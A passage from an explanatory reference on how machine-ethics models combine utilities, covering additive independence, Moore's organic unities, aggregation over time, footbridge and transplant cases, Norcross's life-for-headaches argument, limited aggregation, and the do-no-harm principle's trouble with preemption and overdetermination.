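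A weaker condition is *utility independence*. Health is utility independent of wealth if the agent's preferences among gambles on health are the same whether the agent is rich or poor. This holds in the example, since the agent always prefers the better chance of health, and wealth is likewise utility independent of health. Bacchus and Grove report that if every set of parts is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either a sum or a product of functions of one part each, apart from a constant. The health and wealth numbers fit a product. If h and w are 1 when the agent is healthy and wealthy and 0 otherwise, the utility is (2h + 1)(w + 1) − 1, a formula calculated for this reference.

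The drugs fail even the weaker condition, because the first drug is good for a patient who hasn't taken the second and deadly for one who has.

In the basic causal agency model, the utilitarian principle requires less than additive independence, because the model contains no lotteries and only the ranking of outcomes matters. A sum that assigns 2 to health and 1 to wealth gives the four outcomes utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which rank them in the same order as 5, 2, 1 and 0. The interaction between health and wealth therefore makes no difference unless the model includes probabilities. In the drug example, no plain sum gives the right ranking, because the first drug would have to either always raise the total or always lower it, whether or not the second is taken.

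Bacchus and Grove recommend an intermediate condition, *conditional additive independence*, which requires two groups of variables to be additively independent once the remaining variables are held fixed. They prove that an undirected graph can represent all such independencies exactly. If ten consequences fall into two groups of five with no interaction between the groups, for example, the sum needs at most 62 terms (31 for each group) instead of 1,023, by this reference's own count.

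### Moore's objection: organic unities

Moore thought that adding up the values of parts was a mistake in ethics generally. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* he argued that a whole may be worth far more or far less than the sum of its parts, and he called such a whole *organic*. His example is a person's consciousness of a beautiful object. He held that this consciousness has great value, even though the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it and mere consciousness can also have very little value.

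According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore held that the parts of a whole keep their values, a and b, and that the whole has an additional value c "as a whole". Idealist philosophers such as F. H. Bradley had said that the values of the parts dissolve in the whole. For Moore, the overall value can be calculated as a + b + c. In a causal agency model, c is the utility of an extra variable that is true when both parts are, like the −16 for the two drugs.

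On a rival reading, a part changes its value when it enters the whole, and there is no extra item. The encyclopedia article notes that the two readings can always reach the same overall value. They can still lead to different verdicts under the Pareto principle, as Moore's other main example shows. Moore thought that a wrongdoer's wickedness and suffering are each bad, but that the two together are better than unpunished wickedness.

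Suppose that the wickedness is worth −5, the suffering −3 and their combination +4 (this reference's own numbers). Punishing totals −4 and not punishing −5. On Moore's reading, punishment adds one bad thing and one good thing, so neither option dominates the other and the Pareto principle permits both. On the rival reading, deserved suffering is a single good worth +1. Punishment then adds only a good thing, so it dominates and the Pareto principle forbids mercy. The encyclopedia article describes Moore's reading as more appealing here, because we should feel some sorrow at a deserved punishment and not simple joy.

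Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, discusses a case that is harder for plain addition, in which someone takes pleasure in another person's suffering. If pleasure is good and we add its value to the badness of the suffering, the malicious pleasure makes the situation better. Most people would say the pleasure makes the situation worse, or at least no better.

One reply is Kant's view that happiness is good only in someone with a good will, so malicious pleasure would add no value. Heathwood also describes a reply by Michael Zimmerman, on which "he is pleased" is too unspecific to have a value, and only a fuller description, such as "he is pleased that she is suffering", has one. In a causal model, this would mean assigning utility to a variable for pleasure at that particular thing, and none to a variable for pleasure alone. The utilities can then still be summed, but only because the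 modeller has built the interaction into the variable.

Other alleged organic unities may have simpler explanations. Some philosophers hold that a life that keeps improving is better than one that keeps getting worse, even if the days in each have the same total value. Others hold that a varied life is better than a monotonous one with the same total. Critics reply that improvement and variety have good effects, such as preventing boredom, and that the comparison was supposed to hold these effects constant. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* goes further and casts doubt on Moore's principle itself.

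A modeller can use the format without settling this debate, since extra terms can reproduce any pattern of values. But if Moore is right, the modeller can't infer the value of a combination with certainty from what each part is worth alone, and has to judge each combination separately.

### Disjunctions and Jeffrey's rule

Sometimes we need the value of a less specific description, such as the disjunction "the patient takes at least one of the two drugs". Its value depends on which of the possibilities would come true, so we can't compute it by addition.

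The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out. Divide a proposition p into ways it could be true, p1, p2 and so on, such that exactly one of them holds if p does. The desirability of p is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each is given p:

Des(p) = Σ Des(p_i) · P(p_i | p)

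In this reference's own example, the patient could take only the first drug, only the second or both, with values of 3, 3 and −10. If the three are equally probable, "at least one drug" has an expected value of (3 + 3 − 10)/3 = −4/3. If he has only a 1 in 10 chance of taking both, the expected value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7. The basic causal agency model contains no probabilities, which is a good reason for Lindner and colleagues to leave the utility of disjunctions undefined.

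Jeffrey's rule also applies to the dispute over unspecific acts. A doctor injects the patient whether she gives a proper dose or an improper one. If she would certainly give the improper dose, the rule assigns injecting the value of the patient's death, which is the actualist's answer.

Desirabilities in Jeffrey's sense should not be added together. In the trolley model, the man on the sidetrack dies only if the bystander throws the switch, and that outcome has a total utility of 4. The desirability of "the man on the sidetrack dies" is therefore 4 (this reference's own calculation), although its utility in the model is −1. The utility is what his death contributes to an outcome, while the desirability is the value of everything that would be true along with it, including the survival of the five. Adding the desirabilities of his death and their survival would give 8 and count the same outcome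 twice.

### Utilities for whole outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid the question of how parts combine by giving utilities to worlds, which are complete assignments of values to the variables determined within the model. They state that individual variables have no utility. For the two drugs, we would write down the utilities 0, 3, 3 and −10. Interactions cannot cause errors, because the modeller never derives the utility of a combination from anything else.

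A utility table can have up to 2^n entries, but the utilitarian principle alone needs only one number per option, because each option has one outcome. The trolley case needs two numbers, however many variables describe it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need more entries because they also compare worlds that no action would produce, such as one in which the agent does something else but a chosen variable keeps its old value.

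When only whole outcomes have utilities, we can also use these comparisons to value a part, by changing it, keeping the rest fixed and taking the difference in utility. By this reference's own calculation, taking the first drug raises utility by 3 for a patient who has not taken the second and lowers it by 13 for one who has. Whether a consequence is good can therefore depend on the rest of the outcome, so rules that sort consequences into good and bad, such as the Pareto principle, need further definitions before they can use a table of utilities for whole worlds.

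In practice, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use addition to calculate the utilities in their tables. Daniel, a philanthropist, gains 1 unit for each school or clinic he supports and loses 1 to overheads, so a programme with five schools and four clinics is worth 8. In another example, an agent can save either George or both Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. Each person saved is worth 10, ruining the shoes is worth −10.5, and the trouble of either rescue is worth −1. Saving Tom and Jim totals 8.5 and saving George totals 9, so the agent saves George.

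Those numbers describe what the agent wants, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need to work out what he intends. They would be monstrous as moral utilities, since they give a pair of shoes more weight than a life. The utilitarian principle does not distinguish between the two kinds of utility, so given this table it would require the agent to let two people die for the sake of his shoes.

### Adding over time

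In the models so far, a consequence either occurs or does not, and it doesn't matter when or for how long. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, add up utilities over time as well. They work with *fluents*, which are conditions that can hold at some moments and not at others, such as "the man is dead". The function μ(f, y) gives the utility of the fluent f at the moment y. An action at time t passes their test of net utility if

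To compute the net utility of an action's outcome, take each time y from t + 1 to H, add up the utilities μ(f, y) of the fluents the action starts, and subtract the utilities of the fluents it ends. The sum of these differences over all the times must exceed the threshold γ, which gives the condition Σ from y = t + 1 to H of [Σ μ(f, y) for fluents the action starts − Σ μ(f, y) for fluents it ends] > γ.

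H is the horizon, the last moment that counts, and γ is a positive threshold. In the trolley simulation, death has a utility of −1 at every moment, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5. A death that the action causes therefore counts once for every moment left before the horizon, so with ten moments left it has a total utility of −10.

Read literally, the formula leaves out the people the action saves. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's trolley case, the trolley threatens two people on the main track, and a switch would divert it towards one person on another. The two are alive when the agent acts, so throwing the switch does not end the fluent "dead" for either of them. It only starts that fluent for the third person, so the sum is negative and the action fails the test. Yet Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that their version of double effect permits throwing the switch. They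 simulated the case with and without the action, so they may have compared the two runs, which would give a positive result because fewer people die when the switch is thrown.

The choice of horizon can also decide whether an action passes the utility test. Suppose a vaccination causes pain worth −5 at the first moment and protection worth +1 at every moment (this reference's own example). The total is −2 with three moments before the horizon, so the vaccination fails, but 7 with twelve, so it passes. A longer horizon therefore does not always make the utility test stricter, contrary to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's claim that it gives a stronger version of the doctrine. Their claim is plausible for the ban on intended harms, which then covers more moments.

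They also allow an infinite horizon. If each moment that a person is dead counted as a constant −1, the utilities of one death and two deaths would then both sum to minus infinity, and the two outcomes could no longer be ranked by their sums.

Counting over time still relies on the assumption behind addition, because the formula adds the utilities of separate fluents at each moment. The sketch for systems that plan under uncertainty relies on the same assumption, since the reward for a state is the sum of the utilities of its variables' values. A rule for plans can instead count only the final state, which makes the horizon irrelevant but ignores any suffering that is over by then.

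### Giving priority to the worst harm

When utilities are added, gains in one place can make up for losses in another, and enough small benefits can outweigh the loss of a life. A footnote in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) mentions two rules for combining values that limit such trade-offs, both inspired by the philosopher John Rawls. One maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. The other, a lexicographic maximum, also breaks ties by the utility of the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

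If each of the six people in the trolley case gets +1 for living and −1 for dying (this reference's own calculation), the worst-off person has −1 in both options, because somebody dies whatever the bystander does. The first rule therefore permits both. The lexicographic rule then compares the second worst off, who lives if the bystander throws the switch and dies if he refrains, so it requires throwing the switch, as the utilitarian principle does.

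Both rules require a utility for each person, but the causal agency model has utilities only for variables. If we used the lowest utility of any variable instead, throwing the switch would be better, with a lowest utility of −1 rather than −5, but only because the modeller put five deaths into one variable. With a separate variable for each person, the two options would tie.

A modeller can also imitate priorities within a sum by making some utilities much larger in magnitude than others. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a robot with three ranked laws, whose designers gave a violation of the first law the largest negative utility and a violation of the third the smallest. This preserves the ranking only if lesser violations can never add up to outweigh a greater one. If breaking the third law has a utility of −1 and breaking the second has a utility of −10, eleven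 violations of the third outweigh one of the second. The survey calls the ethics of such a robot extremely fragile, because the designers had to tune the utilities carefully and could check them only by expensive experiments.

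## Cases in which the rules permit serious harm

A rule can permit terrible acts even if every number in the model is sensible. When Lindner and colleagues define the utilitarian principle, they point out that because it judges only outcomes, it allows agents to cause considerable harm and to use immoral means to a goal. The Pareto principle has the same weakness, and it sometimes permits harm that the utilitarian principle forbids.

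### The footbridge and the transplant

In the footbridge case, a trolley is about to kill five workers. The only way to save them is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path, which would kill him. Many people who would throw the switch in the original trolley case think it would be wrong to push him.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, models this case in a format for judging plans. The man has a utility of +1 if he is on the bridge and −1 if he is dead on the track. The five workers together have a utility of +5 if they are alive and −5 if they are dead. Pushing itself has a utility of −1, but a plan's value is the total utility of its final state, which excludes the utilities of actions.

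By this reference's calculation, pushing totals −1 + 5 = 4 and not pushing totals 1 − 5 = −4. The trolley case has the same totals, so the utilitarian principle must give the same verdict. It permits the push and forbids doing nothing, as Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel report. Also counting the −1 for the push itself would lower the total for pushing to 3 but would not change the verdict.

In a causal agency model, the trolley and footbridge cases differ in one equation (this reference's own translation). Let a1 be the action that saves the five, c1 the death of the one and c2 the deaths of the five. Both models contain c1 := a1. In the trolley model c2 := ¬a1, and in the footbridge model c2 := ¬c1, because the man's body stops the trolley. But a1 and c1 have the same value in both options, so the two equations for c2 always return the same result. They give different results only under an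 intervention on c1, which is how the principle of double effect tests whether his death is a means. The Pareto principle permits both pushing and not pushing, just as it permits both options in the trolley case.

Philippa Foot had already raised this problem in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which introduced the trolley case. She asked why, if we should let one person die rather than many, we may not kill people to obtain spare parts for those who need them. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave this case its best-known form in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). Five of a surgeon's patients will die without transplants. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up, and he declines to give up his life for them. The surgeon could kill him and use his organs.

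With the utilities of the trolley case, operating totals 4 and refraining −4, so the utilitarian principle requires the surgeon to kill him. One might object that the operation would make people stop trusting hospitals, which the modeller can add as a consequence with a utility of −x (this reference's own extension). Operating then totals 4 − x, and the principle forbids it if x is greater than 8. Whether the surgeon may operate would therefore depend on how likely people are to find out. If nobody ever will, x is 0 and the surgeon must operate, although most people who think the operation is wrong would think so even if it stayed secret.

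### Headaches against a life

In these cases, one person dies so that more people can live. Adding utilities also allows small benefits to outweigh a life. If a death has a utility of −D and a headache has a utility of −h, then N headaches are worse than the death whenever N is greater than D/h. Utilities in the causal agency model are whole numbers, so the mildest harm has a utility of −1 or lower, and D + 1 such harms always outweigh the death (this reference's own observation). If a death has a utility of −1,000,000, the utilitarian principle requires killing someone to prevent 1,000,001 mild headaches, provided there is no better way to prevent them.

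Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, accepts that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to avoid some sufficiently large, finite number of headaches, a claim he calls *life for headaches*. His argument compares harms of similar severity and doesn't assume that we can measure harms in numbers. For example, one broken ankle is worse than one mild sprain, but enough mild sprains are worse than one broken ankle. Similarly, enough mild headaches are worse than one mild sprain, and enough mutilations are worse than one death. A chain of such comparisons leads from one death to some vast number of headaches, with each step worse than the one before. If "worse than" is transitive, the headaches are worse than the death.

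Someone who rejects the conclusion must reject either a step in the chain or transitivity. Rejecting a step means holding that one harm is worse than any number of the next harm down. Norcross thinks the step down from death is the most likely candidate. But then one death would have to be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and he doubts that anyone could seriously believe this.

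Giving up transitivity can leave an agent with no permissible option. Norcross describes a trolley driver with three buttons. The first causes one death, the second a million broken legs and the third ten billion mild headaches. If he does nothing, all three happen. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches and the headaches are better than the death. Whatever the driver does, something else would have been better, so no option is permissible. The utilitarian principle in a causal agency model cannot produce this result, because it ranks options by numerical totals, and the order of numbers is always transitive.

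Norcross also argues that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, yet few people think there is a moral obligation to impose one, even though the benefit of faster roads is mostly convenience. He considers eight possible differences between the two cases and concludes that none is enough to morally distinguish them. One is that we cannot identify which road victims would have lived under a lower limit. He replies that a governor who bombs a city to kill a handful of unidentified survivors acts no better than one who first records their names.

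Another of the eight differences is consent. Drivers accept a risk in return for a benefit, while the victim in the headache case does not. Norcross replies that the victims of faster traffic include children who did not choose how they travelled, and people who never go near a car but die from the extra pollution. The reply weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a policy under which most people gain from the risks they run still differs from singling out one person to die.

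Perhaps the most important difference is that keeping the speed limit high only lets people die. Norcross distinguishes two versions of the claim that killing is worse than letting die. On the first, killing one person might be as bad as letting a hundred die, so a sufficiently larger amount of convenience could still justify the killing. Only the second, that killing one person is worse than letting any number die, would rule out life for headaches. Norcross tests the second version with a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth if a detector finds anyone in Disneyland at noon. An absent-minded man has wandered in, and the bomb will go off unless a sharpshooter kills him. Norcross thinks it clearly cannot be worse to shoot the man than to let everyone die, including him.

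A year later, in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) used small risks to argue for a similar conclusion. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since on average five of them would die. It is also better that the five million each run this risk than that they each have a moderate headache for a day. By transitivity, it is better that one person dies than that five million people have the headaches.

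### Limits on aggregation

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a well-known counterexample to this kind of adding up, or *aggregation*. Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. As the French social-science website Politika explains, a utilitarian would add up the viewers' utilities. If the shocks have a utility of −10,000 and each viewer's fifteen minutes of uninterrupted viewing has a utility of +1 (this report's own numbers), then with an audience of more than 10,000, leaving Jones there produces more total utility than rescuing him. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint comparable to his.

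Few philosophers want to abandon aggregation altogether. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) reports that many ethicists would save one life rather than any number of fingers, but would save a large enough number of arms rather than one life. So they are inclined to add up harms only if the harms are close enough in size. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) calls its version of this view *Aggregate Relevant Claims*.

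In this version, each person whose well-being is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is *relevant* if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Voorhoeve, in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether a weaker claim is relevant when it competes with a stranger's stronger one. It is relevant if the person who has it, with as much concern for themselves as morality allows, could permissibly satisfy it instead of the stranger's. A person may use their own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic even if those resources could save a stranger's life, but they may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore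 outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey that asked 532 people about both comparisons.

| Can enough cases of paraplegia outweigh one death? | Can enough headaches outweigh one death? | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4.1% |
| Yes | No | 63.9% |
| No | No | 31.2% |
| No | Yes | 0.8% |

Utilitarianism implies the first row, and limited aggregation implies the second. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or members of a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that people interested in aggregation were probably overrepresented. In *How Do People Balance Death Against Lesser Burdens?*, Voorhoeve and Luptakova (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom. An overwhelming majority held views that conflict with the standard principles for allocating health resources,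 under which enough very minor burdens can outweigh a death. However, half of the respondents also did not consistently prioritize the more severe harm, so extra concern for the worst off does not fully explain their answers.

These questions are about whom to help, while life for headaches is about killing. Norcross thinks the difference matters little here, because letting a baby drown in order to deliver a headache cure seems about as wrong as killing someone for the same purpose.

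The utilitarian principle cannot reproduce limited aggregation, whatever utilities the modeller chooses. In an example constructed for this reference, we can prevent either 10,000 cases of paraplegia or ten million broken wrists. Suppose that a broken wrist is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, that ten million broken wrists outweigh 10,000 cases of paraplegia, and that 10,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh one death. With only these two options, limited aggregation implies that we should prevent the broken wrists. If a third option is to save one life, the broken wrists become irrelevant, because the strongest competing claim is then a claim to life, and we should prevent the cases of paraplegia.

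Adding an option has made a forbidden option permissible, which can never happen under the utilitarian principle.

Voorhoeve defends this dependence on the available alternatives. Brown's *Is close enough good enough?* (2019) examines several formal versions of the view and their problems. Mann's *The relevance view* defends it against Patrick Tomlin's charge that it violates plausible consistency requirements. Nobody has found a rule that respects the judgments about headaches and paraplegia and is also as well behaved as a sum, and no such rule can exist if Norcross's chain is sound.

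### The Pareto principle: three deaths or a cake

The Pareto principle does not add up harms, so it never requires killing someone to prevent headaches, however many there are. However, it permits killing someone to prevent a single headache (this reference's own calculation). Each option has a bad consequence that the other lacks, a death if the agent kills and a headache if the agent refrains, so neither option dominates the other.

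The Pareto principle permits a robot either to kill three people or to bake a cake in one of the four models that Lindner and colleagues use to represent the robot's uncertainty about whether people value cakes and deaths. In this model, killing the three people has a utility of −3 and baking the cake has a utility of −1, so the utilitarian principle permits only baking. Lindner and colleagues do not discuss the example as an objection.

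Baking doesn't dominate killing, because its one bad consequence, the unwanted cake, doesn't occur if the robot kills the three people instead. The Pareto principle therefore permits the killing, and would permit it even if three million people died. But if the cake's utility were 0 instead of −1, baking would have no bad consequences and would dominate killing, so the principle would forbid the killing.

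The result also depends on the lack of a harmless alternative. If the robot could do nothing, with no good or bad consequences, that option would dominate both others and the Pareto principle would forbid both. However, no option, even a harmless one, can dominate an option with a good consequence that no alternative has. If killing the three people also gave someone a biscuit that they could not otherwise have, the Pareto principle would permit it even if the robot could do nothing instead (again this reference's own example). The more finely a modeller describes the outcomes, the more often some option will have such an advantage, however trivial.

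Norcross's discussion of incomparable options helps to explain the problem. He compares two ways of stating the consequentialist rule:

- An act is permissible if and only if it is at least as good as every alternative.
- An act is permissible if and only if no alternative is better.

The two rules agree if every pair of options is comparable. If a death and a vast number of headaches are incomparable, the first rule forbids both killing the person and allowing the headaches, while the second permits both. The Pareto principle has the second form, and it treats two options as incomparable whenever each has some advantage over the other. In the first form, it would forbid killing the three people, but it would also forbid baking the cake and leave the robot with no permitted action.

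### Raising the cost of the man's death

A defender of the utilitarian principle might say that the footbridge model uses the wrong numbers. If being pushed to one's death is much worse than −1, giving it a lower value should make the push impermissible.

Suppose that there are N workers on the track, each with a utility of +1 for living and −1 for dying (this reference's own generalisation). The man's survival is worth +1 and his death costs d. Pushing him then totals N − d, and refraining totals 1 − N. The utilitarian principle forbids the push if and only if

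N − d < 1 − N, which means d > 2N − 1.

With five workers, d must be greater than 9.

| Cost of the man's death | Workers | Push | Refrain | Utilitarian verdict on pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −4 | Required |
| 9 | 5 | −4 | −4 | Permissible |
| 10 | 5 | −5 | −4 | Forbidden |
| 10 | 6 | −4 | −5 | Required |

If the man's death has a disutility d of 10, that is enough to protect him when there are five workers but not when there are six. A disutility of 1,000 protects him up to 500 workers. The threshold depends on the encoding. If the value of his survival rises with d, then d only has to be greater than the number of workers, N. Under either encoding, any fixed d is too low once N is large enough.

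This is an objection only for someone who thinks the push is always wrong. Many people who oppose pushing the man to save five would accept it to save a million, and a large finite cost represents their view reasonably well. Someone who holds an absolute prohibition needs a different rule, such as a lexical ranking that first compares the number of people the agent kills and uses other harm only to break ties. Norcross's Disneyland case is an argument against this kind of priority. As with the robot's three ranked laws, a sum can reproduce such a ranking only if the cost of killing exceeds everything else combined, so the modeller would have to reset that cost for each new model.

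The principle has a more serious problem even when N is small. If a death has a utility of −10 because the person loses his life, the death of the man on the sidetrack should too. Throwing the switch then has a total utility of −10 + 5 = −5, compared with −4 for refraining, so the principle also forbids throwing the switch. To permit the switch and forbid the push, the modeller must give the two deaths different utilities because of how they come about.

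### Building constraints into the value of outcomes

A *constraint* is a moral restriction on bringing about the best result, such as a ban on killing innocent people. Some philosophers think we should build constraints into the value of outcomes. James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that we can represent theories with constraints as theories that tell each agent to maximise value, if the value of an outcome can depend on who the agent is. Portmore developed the idea in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) by treating whatever a non-consequentialist theory counts for or against an act as something that makes the outcome better or worse.

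For the footbridge, this means including the act of killing in the outcome. The modeller could add a variable for "the agent kills the man as a means", with the equation k := a1 and a utility of −10. With the other utilities as published, pushing totals 4 − 10 = −6 and refraining −4, so the utilitarian principle forbids the push. The trolley model has no such variable, so throwing the switch remains permissible. The two cases now get different verdicts, but only because the modeller has already decided that killing as a means is especially bad. Critics of Portmore's recipe object to it for the same reason. They argue that the outcome of the push ranks low because pushing is wrong, so the ranking cannot explain why pushing is wrong.

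What the rule permits also depends on whose killings have a negative value. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats violations of rights merely as bad outcomes to minimise, would require us to violate someone's rights whenever this prevented more violations elsewhere. Suppose that five murderers will each kill one person unless the agent kills a sixth, innocent person, and that each death has a utility of −1 and each killing a further −10 (the numbers are this report's own). Killing the sixth person totals −11 and refraining totals −55, so the utilitarian principle requires the killing. Nozick concluded that rights should limit what an agent may do, rather than be a quantity for the agent to maximise.

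Dreier and Portmore can reply that the −10 should apply only to the agent's own killings. Refraining then totals −5 and killing still totals −11, so the principle forbids killing. A causal agency model can easily represent this restriction, because it describes one agent's choice and its utilities need not apply to anyone else.

The rule needs a further change to handle a case in which the agent has planted five bombs and can now save the five victims only by killing a sixth person. All the killings are the agent's own, so the totals are again −11 for killing the sixth person and −55 for letting the five die. If the rule is still to forbid killing the sixth person, the −10 must apply only to a killing that the agent would commit by the present action.

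Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the recipe cannot work for every theory. If it could, calling a theory consequentialist would exclude nothing. He divides consequentialism into three conditions, and shows that some moral theories violate each of them:

- **Agent neutrality:** every agent has the same ranking of outcomes. Dreier's proposal gives this up. Norcross, too, notes that consequentialists widely regard neutrality as essential, and he addresses his own argument only to those who accept it.
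- **No moral dilemmas:** some option is always permissible. In their paper on plans, Lindner and colleagues define a principle based on the first law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, under which a robot may neither cause harm nor allow harm that it could have avoided. No plan satisfies it in either the trolley case or the footbridge case. The utilitarian principle cannot reproduce this result when the number of options is finite.
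- **Dominance:** roughly, the verdicts in different choices have to fit together. Limited aggregation causes trouble here, since the ranking of paraplegia and broken wrists changes when we can also save a life.

Within one finite model, the recipe can produce any list of verdicts that permits at least one option. The modeller gives every permitted option a total utility of 1 and every other option a total of 0, and the utilitarian principle returns that list (this reference's own observation). The choice of rule then contributes nothing to the verdicts, because the utilities only record what the modeller has already decided in some other way. The recipe is informative only if the same utilities must also give acceptable verdicts in other models.

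### Accepting the verdicts or rejecting the cases

A consequentialist can also keep the utilities unchanged and accept the verdicts. Norcross does this for the headaches, and concludes that it is not a decisive objection to consequentialism that it requires killing in that case. His arguments seriously challenge anyone who finds the conclusion absurd but accepts both transitivity and the steps of the chain. They give less support to the verdict on the surgeon. We could agree that one death is better than five and still deny that the surgeon may kill to achieve the better result. Norcross notes that a non-consequentialist can accept his ranking of the outcomes and reject the killing.

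In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare argued that our moral intuitions are suited to the situations we are likely to meet, so they are a poor guide to fantastic ones. A real surgeon could not be sure that the transplants would work, that nobody would find out, or that no other organs were available. A utilitarian should therefore want surgeons to have a firm aversion to killing their patients, and a surgeon with this aversion will find the case in the story repugnant. On this account, the repugnance doesn't show that the verdict would be wrong if all the stipulations were true.

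Hare's reply is more convincing as an account of how surgeons should think than as a defence of a rule that software applies directly. Lindner and colleagues accept that their dilemmas are only more or less realistic, but they expect cases with the same structure to occur in everyday decisions. The program's only information about hospitals is the variables in its model, so if a modeller leaves out the chance of failure and the loss of trust, the utilitarian principle requires the surgeon to kill the young man, even though it would forbid the killing in a more realistic model.

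## Rules that count only the harm an action causes

The utilitarian principle requires the surgeon to kill because it counts a death in the same way whether the surgeon causes it or only fails to prevent it. The do-no-harm principle counts only the harm that the agent's own action causes. It permits an action if and only if the action causes no bad consequence. Lindner and Möllney write this as a formula that must hold in the situation resulting from the action α:

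⋀_c (Bad(c) → ¬Causes(α, c))

The symbol ⋀_c means that the condition applies to every consequence and every negated consequence c. "Causes" refers to but-for causation, so α can satisfy the formula even if bad things happen, as long as they would also have happened without α.

Lindner and Möllney apply the rule to their trolley case with one person on each track. Person 1 dies if the bystander refrains (a2), and person 2 dies if the bystander pulls the lever (a1). The equations are d1 := ¬a1 and d2 := a1, where d1 and d2 are the deaths of persons 1 and 2. Each death has a utility of −1 and each survival +1. Both options have a total utility of 0 and neither dominates the other, so the utilitarian and Pareto principles permit both.

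The do-no-harm principle permits the bystander only to refrain from pulling the lever. If the bystander pulls it, person 2 dies, and setting a1, the variable for pulling, to false would save him, so pulling causes a bad consequence. If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies, but setting a2, the variable for refraining, to false wouldn't save him, because a2 appears in no equation, so refraining doesn't cause his death.

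For the same reason, the number of people on the main track makes no difference. With five million people there, the principle would still forbid throwing the switch and permit refraining. Because it never compares an action with the alternatives, it would permit refraining even if the bystander could save everyone by stopping the trolley with an emergency brake (this reference's own application).

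The principle forbids the surgeon to kill the young man, and it forbids killing anyone to prevent headaches. But it also forbids pushing a button that gives one person a headache and saves five lives, because it rules out any harm, however small. It does not distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect, so it forbids acting in both the switch and footbridge cases.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

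In the boat case, throwing the biggest person into the sea does not count as causing that person's death. If we set a1 to false, so that the crew does not throw the person overboard, the boat sinks and the person drowns with everyone else. Lindner and colleagues draw this conclusion when they apply the principle of double effect to the case. Because the action does not cause the death, the do-no-harm principle also permits it.

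That verdict may seem acceptable, since the person would have died anyway and three others live. Lindner and Bentzen give an example that is harder to accept, in which someone shoots a man who is about to die from poison he took a minute earlier. He would have died without the shot, so it is not a but-for cause of his death, and the do-no-harm principle permits it even though it benefits nobody. The poisoning isn't a but-for cause either, because without it the shot would have killed him.

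This is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause produces an effect before another can. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their definition does not handle such cases. They note that the disjunction "he was shot or poisoned" would pass the but-for test, but the definition allows only single literals as causes.

A modeller could make the principle forbid the shot by describing the death more precisely. The shot is a but-for cause of "he dies at noon from a gunshot", so the principle forbids it if that variable has a negative utility. But if every precisely described death is bad, the principle also forbids a doctor to prolong a patient's life. Suppose a treatment keeps a patient alive from Monday to Tuesday (this reference's own example). The treatment is then a but-for cause of "the patient dies on Tuesday".

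### Three people press a button

The but-for test also fails in cases of *overdetermination*, where more causes combine than are needed to produce the outcome. In an example constructed for this reference, a victim dies if at least two of three people press a button, and all three press it. For the first person, the other two presses are background facts.

| Others who press | If the first person presses | If the first person refrains | Is the press a but-for cause of death? |
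|---|---|---|---|
| None | The victim lives | The victim lives | No |
| One | The victim dies | The victim lives | Yes |
| Two | The victim dies | The victim dies | No |

When all three people press, each is in the situation in the last row. No single press causes the death, so the do-no-harm principle permits every press. If the death has a utility of −1, pressing and refraining both total −1, so the utilitarian principle also permits every press, even though the three people together kill someone.

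If only two of them had pressed, both rules would have forbidden both presses, so adding a third press makes the other two permissible under both. The result is even worse if each person gets a biscuit, worth +1, for pressing. Pressing then totals 0 and refraining totals −1, so the utilitarian principle requires all three to press. The Pareto principle does too, because pressing adds a good consequence and no bad one.

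### Parfit's harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a similar case with a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer had one victim and turned the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

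A boolean model cannot represent pain that grows in tiny steps, so the modeller has to choose a threshold. If a victim is in severe pain once 900 of the thousand torturers have pressed, then no press is a but-for cause of the pain when all thousand press, and the do-no-harm principle permits every press. If the threshold is 1,000, each press is a but-for cause of a thousand people's severe pain, and the principle forbids every press (this reference's own comparison).

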